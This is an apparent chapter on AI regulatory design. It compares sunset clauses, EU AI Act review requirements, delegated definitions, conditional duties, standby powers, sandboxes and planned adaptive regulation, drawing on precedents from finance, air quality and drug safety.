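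The invented example of waiting and early mandates helps show when an end date is useful. Suppose a mandate with a perfect test lapses after period 1, and legislators renew it with probability *q* if the danger proves real and never otherwise. The expected cost is 10 in period 1 and 0.2 × (10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) in period 2, or 30 − 18*q* in total. A mandate without an end date has an expected cost of 20 − 8*r*, where *r* is the chance of revising it. If *r* is 0.5, the end date helps only if *q* is above 0.78. Waiting has an expected cost of 22 − 18*a*, where *a* is the chance of tightening, so a mandate with an end date beats waiting only if *q* is at least 0.44 higher than *a*. Renewing a law would have to be much easier than passing one, as it was for most of the PATRIOT Act powers but not for the weapons ban.

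### Mandatory reviews

A review clause leaves a rule in force and requires someone to study it. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the reviews the AI Act requires. Every year the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must judge whether its AI Office has enough power, and by August 2029 it must report on the whole Act. The 2029 report will be the first required review to cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, four years after those duties began to apply.

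The Commission must study and report. It has to propose an amendment only "where appropriate" or "if necessary", and Parliament and the Council do not have to vote on its findings.

The European Commission's first yearly assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and rests largely on evidence from a year earlier. Most of the member states participating in the discussions saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had so little experience with it. A public consultation drew 547 responses, but officials counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the lists, which probably overstates support for keeping them unchanged.

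Commission staff also sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents and found one clear gap in the Act, which did not ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council had already agreed to ban such systems thirteen days before the report came out. Public anger in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, probably contributed more to the ban than the review did. The ban was part of the Omnibus, which did not come out of the review process either. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

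The yearly review could matter more for the high-risk list than for the bans, because the Commission can change the list itself, while changing the bans requires legislation. So far the Commission has preferred to wait. When one member state asked whether therapy chatbots that do not count as medical devices should be high-risk, it decided to gather more evidence once the high-risk rules apply. The Omnibus then postponed those rules to December 2027, which also delays the evidence that the next few reviews would need.

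### Delegated definitions

A legislature can let an agency define which developers the law covers, so that the definition can change without a new statute. Winter and Bullock favour this for the term "frontier model", since agencies can update a definition faster and more reliably than legislatures. They criticise the EU AI Act for leaving many details to officials while writing into the statute that duties apply to models rather than companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new one with duties of its own.

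The main objection to delegation is that whoever controls the definition decides who is regulated, and voters cannot remove agency officials. Start-ups also want a guarantee that only large companies will have to comply, which a statute can give more firmly than an agency. Winter and Bullock accept that delegation makes regulation less democratically accountable, and would reduce this problem by limiting what agencies may decide and having elected officials supervise them. A legislature could also set a range, for example 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and let the agency move the threshold within it. Companies far outside the range would know whether the rules applied to them.

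Congress gave financial regulators a similar power in 2010, when it let a council of them choose which large financial companies other than banks needed stricter supervision. The council chose the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. MetLife persuaded a judge to cancel its designation in 2016. GE Capital lost its designation the same year after selling most of its lending business, which was arguably a success for the policy. Under the next administration, the council released AIG and Prudential, and by late 2018 no designated companies remained. A delegated definition can therefore be loosened without a vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would allow its compute threshold to be loosened this way but not tightened.

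### Conditional duties

A conditional duty begins only when a stated event happens, such as a model reaching a certain capability or causing a serious incident. People who disagree about how close the danger is can more easily agree on such a duty, because sceptics who expect the event never to happen lose little by accepting it. It also removes the need for a second vote when industry may be strongest.

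When a clause is triggered by an event, somebody still has to decide that the event has occurred. Under California's SB 53, developers choose their own danger thresholds and judge when a model has crossed them. The EU's compute threshold is more objective, and a developer that reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but compute is a weak indicator of danger. An incident is easier to recognise than a capability, but by the time one occurs, the harm may already have happened.

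The EU nearly adopted a conditional start for its high-risk rules. The Commission proposed that the rules for uses such as hiring should begin six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The Commission would have been judging the readiness of a system it was partly responsible for. Legislators instead fixed the start at 2 December 2027, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the rules cannot start earlier even if the standards are ready.

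Conditional duties have a longer record in American banking law. Regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open in the 1980s, so in 1991 Congress required regulators to restrict a bank once its capital fell below set levels, and normally to close it within months if it had almost no capital left. GAO found in 2011 that most of the banks that fell below these levels since 2006 had failed or were still in trouble. Banks often recognise losses late, so their capital looks adequate until little can be done. GAO suggested adding earlier warning signs.

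A duty that depends on an AI developer's own test results could start late for similar reasons, especially if testers did not try hard to draw out the model's abilities. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting any one of several events start the duty, such as an outside evaluator's finding, a serious incident or evidence published by a regulator.

### Standby powers and sandboxes

A standby power is one that a legislature grants before anybody needs it. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be an AI example. Such powers can work well. In 2004, after the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress expanded the FDA's power to authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency. The FDA used it in December 2020 to authorise the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, months before full approval. That power temporarily relaxed a strict rule. OSHA's emergency standards, which tighten rules,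 have a much poorer record.

Once an official has used a standby power, the limits on it may not hold. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress did not vote on ending any emergency until 2019, and President Trump vetoed the resolution. Similarly, the official who issued an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could renew it. Requiring a judge's approval for repeated renewals would be a stronger limit.

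Governments can also keep experts on standby. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists who could advise the US government in a crisis.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows its agreed plan in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act during the trial. The Omnibus lets the AI Office run its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential sandbox in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it, which shows that the companies benefited but not that the regulator wrote better rules.

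Sandboxes can become a way around the law. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a 2025 bill, would let AI companies obtain two-year waivers from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years. Disclosure laws give frontier developers few rules to be exempted from, so a sandbox would be more useful for testing stricter rules. Regulators could test audits with volunteer developers before making them compulsory, as the FAA did with safety management systems.

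### Planned adaptive regulation

The most ambitious approach is to schedule a reconsideration and fund the research needed for it. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that did both. Presidents from Carter to Clinton had told agencies to review old rules, but only George H. W. Bush's 1992 effort produced a public account of what agencies had done.

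They collected 32 initiatives. Nineteen came from agencies concerned with health, safety or the environment, four came from other agencies, and nine covered the whole government. They first checked whether each initiative had happened and had changed the substance of rules, which eliminated more than half. Six of those eliminated were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anybody had kept them. They then dropped programmes that changed rules without gathering new evidence or gathered evidence without changing rules. The car safety agency, for example, published many studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no study that had led to an adjustment.

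Only five programmes were left:

| Programme | How it learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | Scientific review every five years, by law | Late, and sometimes started only after lawsuits |
| Aircraft safety | Independent investigation of every civil crash | Depends on accidents |
| Drug safety after approval | Reports of side effects | Few incentives for doctors to report |
| Human nutrition standards | Expert panels | Regular funding ended in the 1990s |
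| Animal nutrition standards | Expert panels | Declining funding |

Five may be too high a count, since McCray and colleagues call the long-standing drug programme a weak form of planned adaptation. The sample was also informal, so it may have missed other programmes.

The air quality programme is the most convincing example. The EPA has completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Early rules on airborne particles targeted visible smoke. When research showed that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA changed what it measured, first to particles below 10 micrometres and then to those below 2.5. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. American fuel-economy law has never been corrected in this way, and the main difference is that the air quality statute was written with the expectation that the measure would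 change. Politics can still influence the reviews. The EPA left the yearly limit for fine particles unchanged in 2020, lowered it in 2024 and asked a court in 2025 to strike down the lower limit.

In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides on the rule. McCray and colleagues found that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed planned adaptation on agencies. Officials worry that companies will not take a rule seriously if it may soon change, and agencies have little money for reopening old decisions. Regulators and researchers later discussed planned adaptation for newer technologies, including self-driving cars and synthetic biology, at a 2016 conference described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018). For AI, scientists outside the enforcement agency could review evaluation methods each year, with money set aside for the studies they request.

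### Which way each device pushes

| Device | Chance of tightening a light law | Chance of revising a bad mandate | How opponents could use it against a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Higher if industry also wants renewal | Much higher | Prevent a vote until the rule lapses |
| Review clause alone | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Use a review as a reason to delay |
| Delegated definition | Higher for who is covered, but not for what they must do | Higher for the same question | Narrow the definition after an election |
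| Conditional duty | Much higher, if the trigger is clear | Little change | Refuse to find that the trigger has occurred |
| Standby power | Higher for temporary limits | Higher if it allows exemptions | Grant exemptions that become permanent |
| Sandbox | Higher only if it tests stricter rules | Higher | Turn waivers into the normal rule |
| Planned adaptation | Higher | Higher | Choose reviewers who favour a looser rule |

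A legislator who mainly fears that a disclosure law will never grow stricter would probably gain most from a conditional duty, such as audits that begin after a serious incident. One who mainly fears a bad test should prefer planned adaptation to a sunset clause for the whole law. An end date for the test alone could still be useful if the general duty to keep risks low stayed in force after the test lapsed. These judgments rest on a few cases.

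These revisions cost companies money. McCray and colleagues speculate that many would prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. If setting up under a new rule costs 8, the invented figure used earlier, a company that has to start again every two years spends 4 a year on set-up alone, compared with 0.8 if the rule lasts ten years.

Unplanned changes also discourage preparation. A company that was ready for the EU's high-risk rules in August 2026 had spent the money sixteen months early, while competitors that bet on a delay saved theirs. If more companies make that bet next time, legislators will have another reason to postpone. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

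A fixed calendar with long notice would reduce these costs. Frontier developers could probably cope with yearly changes to test methods better than most companies, because they have to test each new model anyway. Changes to which companies the rules cover are harder to absorb, especially for a smaller company that has never had to comply, so they should come less often and with more warning.
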